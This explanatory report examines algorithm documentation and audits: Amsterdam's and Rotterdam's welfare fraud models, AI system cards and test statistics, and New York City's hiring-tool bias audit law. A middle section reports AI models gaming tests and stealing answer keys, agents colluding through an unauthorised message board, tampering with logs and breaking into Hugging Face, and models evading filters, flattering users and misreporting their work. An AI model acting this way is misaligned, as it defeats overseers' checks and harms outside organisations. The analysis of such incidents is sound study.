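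The register entry shows how a forecast can mislead without being false. Officials wrote that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and selected applications better than staff. Both statements were reasonable summaries of the tests. However, the team had adjusted the model until it passed, which made the results weaker evidence about new cases than a pass at the first attempt would have been. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still contains the forecast and has no results from the pilot.

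### Did the process fail?

The critics have a strong case. The city followed nearly every recommendation for responsible AI, but its forecast was wrong about both fairness and efficiency. The expert reviewers approved the project. Benefit recipients said from the start that it could discriminate, but the city did not follow their advice, and real applicants then bore that risk. IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion that the city could have spent the money on hiring people to have more personal contact with residents.

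However, the city had decided before the pilot what it would measure, and it stopped when the results were unsatisfactory. De Koning said officials had never taken the attitude that the model must work. Critics had predicted discrimination in general, but hardly anyone would have guessed that a model initially biased against foreigners and men would end up wrongly flagging more women and Dutch nationals, and only a trial could reveal this.

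The second reading better explains how accountability worked here. Officials had to explain the results to elected politicians, and the project ended. But the assessments did little by themselves to bring this about. They gave the city definitions and a baseline, without which the pilot's figures would have meant much less. The outcome then depended on an alderman who was willing to stop the project. Groot Wassink told the council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised the decision to keep it. Officials in a city with no recent scandal, or no opposition paying attention, might have given the project team the 12 more months it wanted.

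From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a comparable model, which it built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose about 1,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and its fraud label covered accidental as well as deliberate breaches. The code contained a script to check whether the model gave certain groups more high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, who led the work on model cards, called it "essentially random guessing". The city said it suspended the model after other internal checks found bias that it could not remove.

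Outsiders know this because they obtained the model itself. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes nearly two years of requests and negotiations, through which the journalists got the source code and finally the model file. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the code of a web page of charts. The journalists could then make two copies of the records, mark everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compare the scores. This isolates the effect of a single input, which a written assessment can't do. But they had no investigation results broken down by group, so they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. In Amsterdam they had both the model and those results, so they could count how many people in each group were wrongly flagged.

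Stopping Smart Check left Amsterdam relying on caseworkers, who have biases too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this uncomfortable because many of de Zwart's objections also apply to people. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always thought so. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. In its 2024 letter, the city conceded that it could not prevent bias, because everyone has some, and planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would also provide evidence about people whom nobody suspects, which Smart Check's training data lacked.

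Testing human decisions does not guarantee a quick remedy either. UWV, a national benefits agency, found in an internal analysis that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). UWV's board had the analysis for about ten months before journalists reported it in October 2026 and the minister called for an investigation.

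## What can developers of general-purpose AI models document about behaviour they did not design?

Smart Check used 15 facts to make one kind of judgement, so Amsterdam's officials could state in advance what they wanted from it and count how often it was wrong. A large language model may draft a letter, give advice about a rash or work for hours as an agent, which means carrying out a task by itself with software tools. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and computer code, then trains it further by rewarding the kinds of response the developer prefers. Nobody decides on each of its possible behaviours, so the developer finds out how it does these tasks largely by testing it.

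The developer still decides which data to include, which responses to reward and what safeguards to add, but these decisions are only indirectly connected to any particular answer the model gives. In the hospital case, an informed reader could have become suspicious on learning that the target variable was cost. By contrast, a reader who learns that a language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text can infer almost nothing about what it will do. AI companies' documents about these models therefore consist mostly of test results.

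### What a system card contains

The American company Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. The card covers much the same topics as the July *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Opus 5. The July card runs to more than 190 pages, and its contents list shows how Anthropic divided them among the topics.

| Part of the Opus 5 card | Pages | What it covers |
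|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 | Training data, paid workers, rules for users, outside testers |
| Catastrophic risks | 23 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, harm from a model acting against its developer's wishes |
| Cybersecurity | 16 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Harmful requests | 17 | Child safety, self-harm, elections, political bias |
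| Work as an agent | 10 | Use by criminals and propagandists, resistance to hidden instructions |
| Alignment | 41 | Deception, overconfidence, cooperation with misuse, conduct during trial use |
| Model welfare | 29 | The model's apparent attitude to its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 43 | Coding, mathematics, science, office work |

Alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends, gets 41 pages, while the training data gets less than one. Anthropic says it used publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, and that it filtered the result. This would answer only a few of the 50 or so questions in a datasheet. Such brief accounts are normal for the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed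 the least.

The Opus 5.5 card includes unfavourable results. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards it has in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. A customer who wants to use the model for security work can learn something from these results that no description of its training would reveal.

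Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself. Outside testers contribute to the cards, but their work can be narrow. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access for ten working days and used five tasks to study whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. So the external testing that the card describes as consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about AI research provides no outside opinion on whether the model is honest.

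The cards also give overall judgements of risk, but without a points system like Canada's. For example, Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 could not stand in for the few experts able to develop a new biological weapon, partly because it still had several weaknesses of an earlier model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, agreed with a similar decision about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe", and wanted to know what result would have crossed the threshold.

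Mowshowitz rejected another of the card's judgements, about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research enough to cross a threshold. METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three.

### What a clean result supports

If a model passes all 1,000 of a developer's tests for some dangerous behaviour, the developer can rule out a high failure rate but can't conclude that the rate is zero. A model that fails once in 5,000 uses would usually pass 1,000 tests as well. A short calculation shows which rates the result rules out.

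Let p be the model's chance of failing on any one occasion. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

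For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%, so the evidence is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures in a million uses. A popular model reaches a million uses quickly. The developer would need three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one in a million.

Anthropic calls its automated audit, which puts a model through simulated scenarios, its most comprehensive alignment test. The audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios for Opus 5.5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). It produces graded scores instead of a pass or fail, and no model gets through it without fault. Even if a behaviour never appeared in 2,000 independent scenarios, the upper bound on its rate would still be 0.15%, or 1,500 in a million.

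Rarer behaviour can matter. While Anthropic's staff were using Opus 5 before its release, monitoring found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to get into a service it was not authorised to use. Anthropic put the rate at under 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses has an 82% chance of never appearing in 2,000 tests. Anthropic detected these attempts because it was monitoring a lot of ordinary work.

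The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and it is easy to overstate how independent they are. If a developer writes 20 versions of each of 50 scenarios, the 1,000 tests may give little more information than 50 would. In the worst case, where all 20 versions of a scenario always produce the same result, the bound is about 6%.

The tests must also resemble the uses. In the earlier fraud example, a change in the share of fraudulent claims was enough to make most of the flags wrong. With a language model, much more can change between testing and use, including the length of the task, the tools available and what the user wants. A model may behave better in use than in tests, because many safety tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour and ordinary users seldom try so hard to do that. A model that fails 1% of such tests may fail far less often in practice, but the test result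 alone isn't enough to work out how much less.

### When the model recognises a test

Unlike Smart Check, a language model can sometimes detect whether it is in a trial or in real use. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases from a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web, in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

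Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Anthropic has looked for it inside its models as well as in what they write. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity goes through each transcript of the automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figures below are Anthropic's, as collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

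| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The method depends on one set of software tools interpreting another, and cheema finds Anthropic's wording so confusing that the true frequency is unclear. The post's more serious complaint is that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Readers know that it affects some choices, but not whether it makes the model look better or worse, or by how much.

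A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than usual. If it is more careful, its results will be better than its usual behaviour warrants. In the web-search cases, recognising the test led the model to try to get the answer key, which is worse behaviour but would still raise its score.

If a model passed all 2,000 scenarios but had recognised 36% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 1,280 would be evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate would then rise from 0.15% to 0.23%. This modest increase assumes that the investigators found every case of recognition, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

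Recognition also makes models harder to compare. If a new model scores better than the old one on the same audit, it may have improved or become better at recognising audits. A card that gives both the scores and the recognition rate at least lets readers see the problem. To tell which explanation is right, the developer would have to repeat the tests with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, or compare the results with its behaviour in real use.

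### What the developer intended

A company can document its intentions much more easily than a model's behaviour. Anthropic publishes a constitution, a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have. In it, the company asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Someone who read only the constitution would not guess that recognising a test might influence the model's choices in a third or more of audit transcripts.

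The gap can arise even when the company is sincere. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer can therefore truthfully document that it trained its model to be honest without establishing in which contexts the model is honest.

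More detail about the training data would help answer some questions, such as whether the developer used copyrighted books or included the answers to a test, but it would be less useful for judging how the model behaves. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A datasheet could accurately report that the developer had screened such data without revealing this effect.

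An episode at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows both the weakness and the usefulness of such records. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that the chatbot had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its published specification for model behaviour already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

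OpenAI wrote the following month that the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update. It had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for a new card with every release, but a new card for this update would have contained the same good results.

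OpenAI explained that it had chosen to add a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that it believed this had weakened another reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The clicks were a stand-in for a good answer, much as cost was a stand-in for medical need, and people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. A record of the new reward might have led a sceptical reader to ask for a sycophancy test, but the reader could not have learned from it how the combined rewards would affect the model's behaviour.

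### A warning in June and a break-in in July

In June 2026 METR tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautioned that its instructions could affect how often the model cheated. OpenAI knew about the finding, because its legal and communications staff had to approve the summary before METR published it on 26 June.

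Eleven days later, OpenAI agents began cheating on a much larger scale while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that Anthropic also used for its Opus 5 card. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, learned about the week of 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

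About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, which they reached through a previously unknown software flaw. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not discover the break-in until a week later. OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring and improved the isolation of its test environments. California has since sued the company over the attack.

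GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, so METR's summary had described the relevant fault in advance. The summary did not predict the event, since a high cheating rate on software tasks is very different from hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company. Eleven days was also very little time to retrain a model. But OpenAI could have isolated its tests more securely without retraining, and it had good reason to, because the model was known to exploit bugs in its test environment.

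Another model that played a key part was unreleased, and OpenAI had not publicly named it. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, but their own staff may have been using the model for weeks by then, so the card comes too late for outsiders trying to judge the danger of internal testing.

The break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests found three cases in which Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations. That search missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment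 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In all four cases Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and the connection was real. This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because the models had every reason to think they were in a test while their actions affected organisations that had nothing to do with it. The constitution advises Claude to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test.

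Some documents came out too early to take account of the incidents. Anthropic did not know what an early version of Opus 4.6 had done in January until months after it released the model. In the July card for Opus 5, it rated overall alignment risk "very low". That card appeared three days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in and six days before Anthropic disclosed its own first three cases. In the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic followed the August risk report and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". A one-word change gives readers little information, but the company did revise its judgement when it had new evidence. By contrast, Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check still contains the original forecast.

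### A model that failed its tests

Internal tests can also stop a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed at the end of September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the company gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted.

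Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for such reasons.

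The GPT-4o update had passed because nobody was testing for what went wrong. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had tests for both faults and an earlier model to compare it with. Comparing two models requires less extensive testing than guaranteeing that one is safe. The tests don't have to cover every situation the model will meet, as long as they are hard enough to show that one model behaves worse than the other. A bad result is also difficult to explain away as evaluation awareness, because a model that knew it was being tested would normally have reason to behave better.

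OpenAI had also changed its procedures by then. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model must pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it, and the company monitors everything its agents do, including their written reasoning. These measures apply during the period that a system card does not cover. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how strict the measures are, and they learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's failed tests from the press.

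### What developers must publish or file

Until recently, companies could choose whether to publish any of this. Two American states now have laws for developers of the most powerful models, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act. The European Union's code of practice for these developers is voluntary, but it gives them a recognised way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act.

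| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside testers | Much the same, since New York amended its law to follow California's | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to deal with serious risks |
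| For officials | Summaries of the risks from internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework and a report on each of the riskiest models; serious incidents; technical documentation on request |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the duties behind it began that August, and the European Commission's power to enforce them a year later |

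California's most extensive requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act itself, apart from the code, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's July card refers to a single compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code, so one set of documents can serve several governments.

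For companies that already published system cards, the California report adds little. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk matters more, as does its requirement that developers send officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Such a summary could have covered the unnamed OpenAI model, though the public might not have seen the summary. None of the three sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of tests. Developers largely decide what to measure and what result would be unacceptable, then explain how they did it.

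Incident reports may be more informative because they describe what a model has done, but the definitions of an incident are narrow. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and injured nobody, meets either definition.

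The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to think one has occurred. OpenAI took a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic took about seven months to find what its model had done in January.

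## What happened when New York City made employers publish bias audits?

New York City's requirements for hiring software are more prescriptive than the laws on general-purpose models, which largely let developers decide what to measure. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers that use certain tools must have an outsider test the tools for bias every year and must publish the results. The city's rules also set out the calculation. The city council passed the law in November 2021, but enforcement did not begin until 5 July 2023, after two rounds of draft rules and public comment. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

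### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend job applicants or candidates for promotion. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice, but not software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

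The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. This means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law would cover an employer that gave a test score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not one that used the same software and gave all three equal weight.

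An employer can't use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or license auditors. The employer must arrange the audit, although the vendor usually holds much of the information needed.

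The employer then posts a summary on its website. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

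The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they found it unclear whether the city would count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

### A test with no failing mark

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and then its impact ratio, the measure pymetrics also used. The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, so an average for all women can't hide a low rate for Black women.

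The law sets no failing ratio, and the city's guidance confirms that employers do not have to act on the results. One of the city's examples is an audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might still be breaking other laws against discrimination, and a ratio below 0.8 could lead to a federal investigation or a lawsuit under the four-fifths rule of thumb.

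Some tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of their scoring rates is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

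### When employers pool their data

An auditor may combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. This makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable result. But employers use the tool differently and attract different applicants, so a combined figure may not describe any of them. In this example, two employers contribute to one audit.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
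|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60, for women |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 0.80, for men |
| Pooled | 130 of 500 (26%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | 1.00 |

Employer A selects women at well under four-fifths of the rate for men, but the pooled audit shows exactly equal rates. This is because Employer B selects women at a higher rate than men, and although its gap is smaller, it has four times as many applicants, so the two gaps cancel out.

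The rules let an employer rely on other employers' data if it has given the auditor the data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. They set no minimum for the employer's share of the data, and the employers do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job. Employer A could therefore hand over its 200 records and post a ratio of 1.00. A third employer could post the same ratio before first using the tool, with no way of knowing whether its own results would be closer to A's or B's.

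Pooling employers' data can also create a gap in selection rates that no single employer has. Suppose one employer has 80 male and 20 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 20 male and 80 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate, but the pooled rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses. Lawful pooling of several employers' data could explain this, but a job applicant reading one of the reports would probably assume that it described that company's hiring. The pymetrics data showed how misleading that assumption can be, because an acceptable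 overall ratio hid adverse impact in individual positions.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. After checking the findings and writing to employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

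An outsider can't tell why the students found no report for an employer, so the study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool does not play a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an unfavourable audit that it prefers not to publish. Some reports may have been on pages that the students did not find.

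Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term describes what the public can know, and does not mean that an employer has partly complied. Researchers can count the employers that publish reports, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

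Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools may reduce algorithmic bias, but applicants benefit only if the people who replace the software are fairer than it was.

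The reports were also hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit report. Employers put the documents in footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often beside privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

### What the auditors encountered

A companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), suggests why so few reports appeared. The researchers interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some who knew how officials had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow its definition of a hiring tool. Many of the auditors' clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money, since the law might not cover them.

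Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues think this could be rational, because a low ratio might help someone sue the employer, and a federal case could cost much more than the city's fine. A law that requires disclosure but sets no minimum ratio can therefore discourage the employers with the worst results from disclosing them.

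Vendors were another obstacle. They often held the records an auditor needed, and some were reluctant to release them because of trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements. Auditors who got the records had wide discretion over which ones to use. One told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor said they would never do so, but a reader of the published table would have trouble spotting such a selection. The city requires an explanation if the auditor limits the data to a particular place or period, but it does not say which to use.

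Auditors also found that some clients had no record of applicants' race or sex. The city forbids auditors from guessing these details, but some interviewees said that guessing continued, often based on applicants' names. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the national population is. An impact ratio calculated this way reveals little about how the tool treats the women who apply.

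The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only calculated and reported the results, while others helped clients prepare for the audit or advised them on fixing problems afterwards. Several thought that an auditor who gave advice was no longer independent, but one said that working closely with clients on their data led to a better audit. Groves and colleagues also heard that some employers had another department of their own company do the audit, which seems to conflict with the rules on independence.

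The audits did change some companies. One auditor said clients first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Another auditor found that a written account of a tool gave other staff a basis for discussing how the company used AI. Despite these benefits, Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of audits.

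### What the published ratios showed

The students' search covered the law's first months. Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and found 44 reports published up to early November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had posted one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

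The two studies appear to disagree about how common bias is. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. The studies used different samples and counted low ratios differently. An audit with the full set of sexes, races and combinations has 23 ratios, so it can contain a low one even when most are above 0.8.

All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed fewer clear patterns.

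Some low ratios may be due to chance, especially in small groups. In another of the city's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If one more woman moved forward, the ratio would be 0.90. The rules don't require a confidence interval, and the city has set no standard for statistical significance, so readers have to judge from the group sizes whether a low ratio could be due to chance.

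The published audits give critics evidence that some tools had large gaps between groups. They also show that some employers were willing to publish unfavourable figures. But they are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because the employers that published were not a random sample.

An auditor may use test data if there are too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither audit is good evidence of what happens to real applicants.

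It was also difficult to follow a tool over time. Of the 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 to a report from 2024. Some organisations erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Few reports had a version number, so a better ratio in the second year might mean that the vendor had improved the tool, that different people had applied, or that the auditor had chosen different data.

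### People missing from the calculation

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of people, but the reports in the student study omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company Eticas sells these audits, want the city to abolish the exception. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they point out that even men of two or more races make up less than 2% of the city's population, as do women of two or more races.

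The rules partly remedy this by requiring auditors to publish the size and the selection or scoring rate of any group they exclude, so a reader could work out the ratio. The law requires no figures for age, disability or pregnancy, although discrimination on these grounds has long been a concern in hiring.

Missing information about applicants is a larger problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were more people with missing details than with complete ones. The researchers calculated how far this could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x applicants have unknown details, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

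s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool selected none of them, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and 50% of white applicants, the most-selected group. The published ratio is 0.90. If the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, the rate for Black applicants could be from 30% (90 of 300) to 63% (190 of 300). With the white rate held at 50%, the ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27.

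When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a ratio comfortably above 0.8 may be less reassuring than it looks, though neither estimates how many tools are biased.

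The reports would be more useful if they included how many of the people with missing details the tool selected. The auditor knows this number, but the law doesn't require reporting it. If it were 50 of the 100 in the example, the lowest possible selection rate for Black applicants would be 90 out of 250, or 36%, and the ratio could be no lower than 0.72.

### What a ratio cannot explain

A published ratio of 0.70 for women could have several causes, each calling for a different remedy. The model may have learned from past employees who were mostly men, or its target variable may favour people who never took parental leave. The employer may have set an unusually high cut-off, or an advertisement may have attracted many women without the necessary qualifications.

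The published summary has little that would help a reader choose between them. It does not have to include the target variable, the inputs or the employer's cut-off. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find out which job the tool was for. They suggest auditors could attach a datasheet or model card describing the audit data and the cut-offs.

A good ratio is equally hard to interpret. With enough applicants, a tool that chose among them by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 for every group, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out more generally that equal selection rates don't show whether a tool judges qualifications accurately. The calculation also usually covers only one step in the hiring process. An applicant who passes the software may then face a biased interviewer, and the audit would not detect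 that bias.

Applicants also cannot use the audit to decide whether to ask for a human reviewer, because employers do not have to publish the same figures for their recruiters, whose results might be worse. Amsterdam could compare Smart Check with its caseworkers only because officials had tested both.

### How the city enforced the law

The law's weaknesses would matter less if officials checked what employers published. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, found the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

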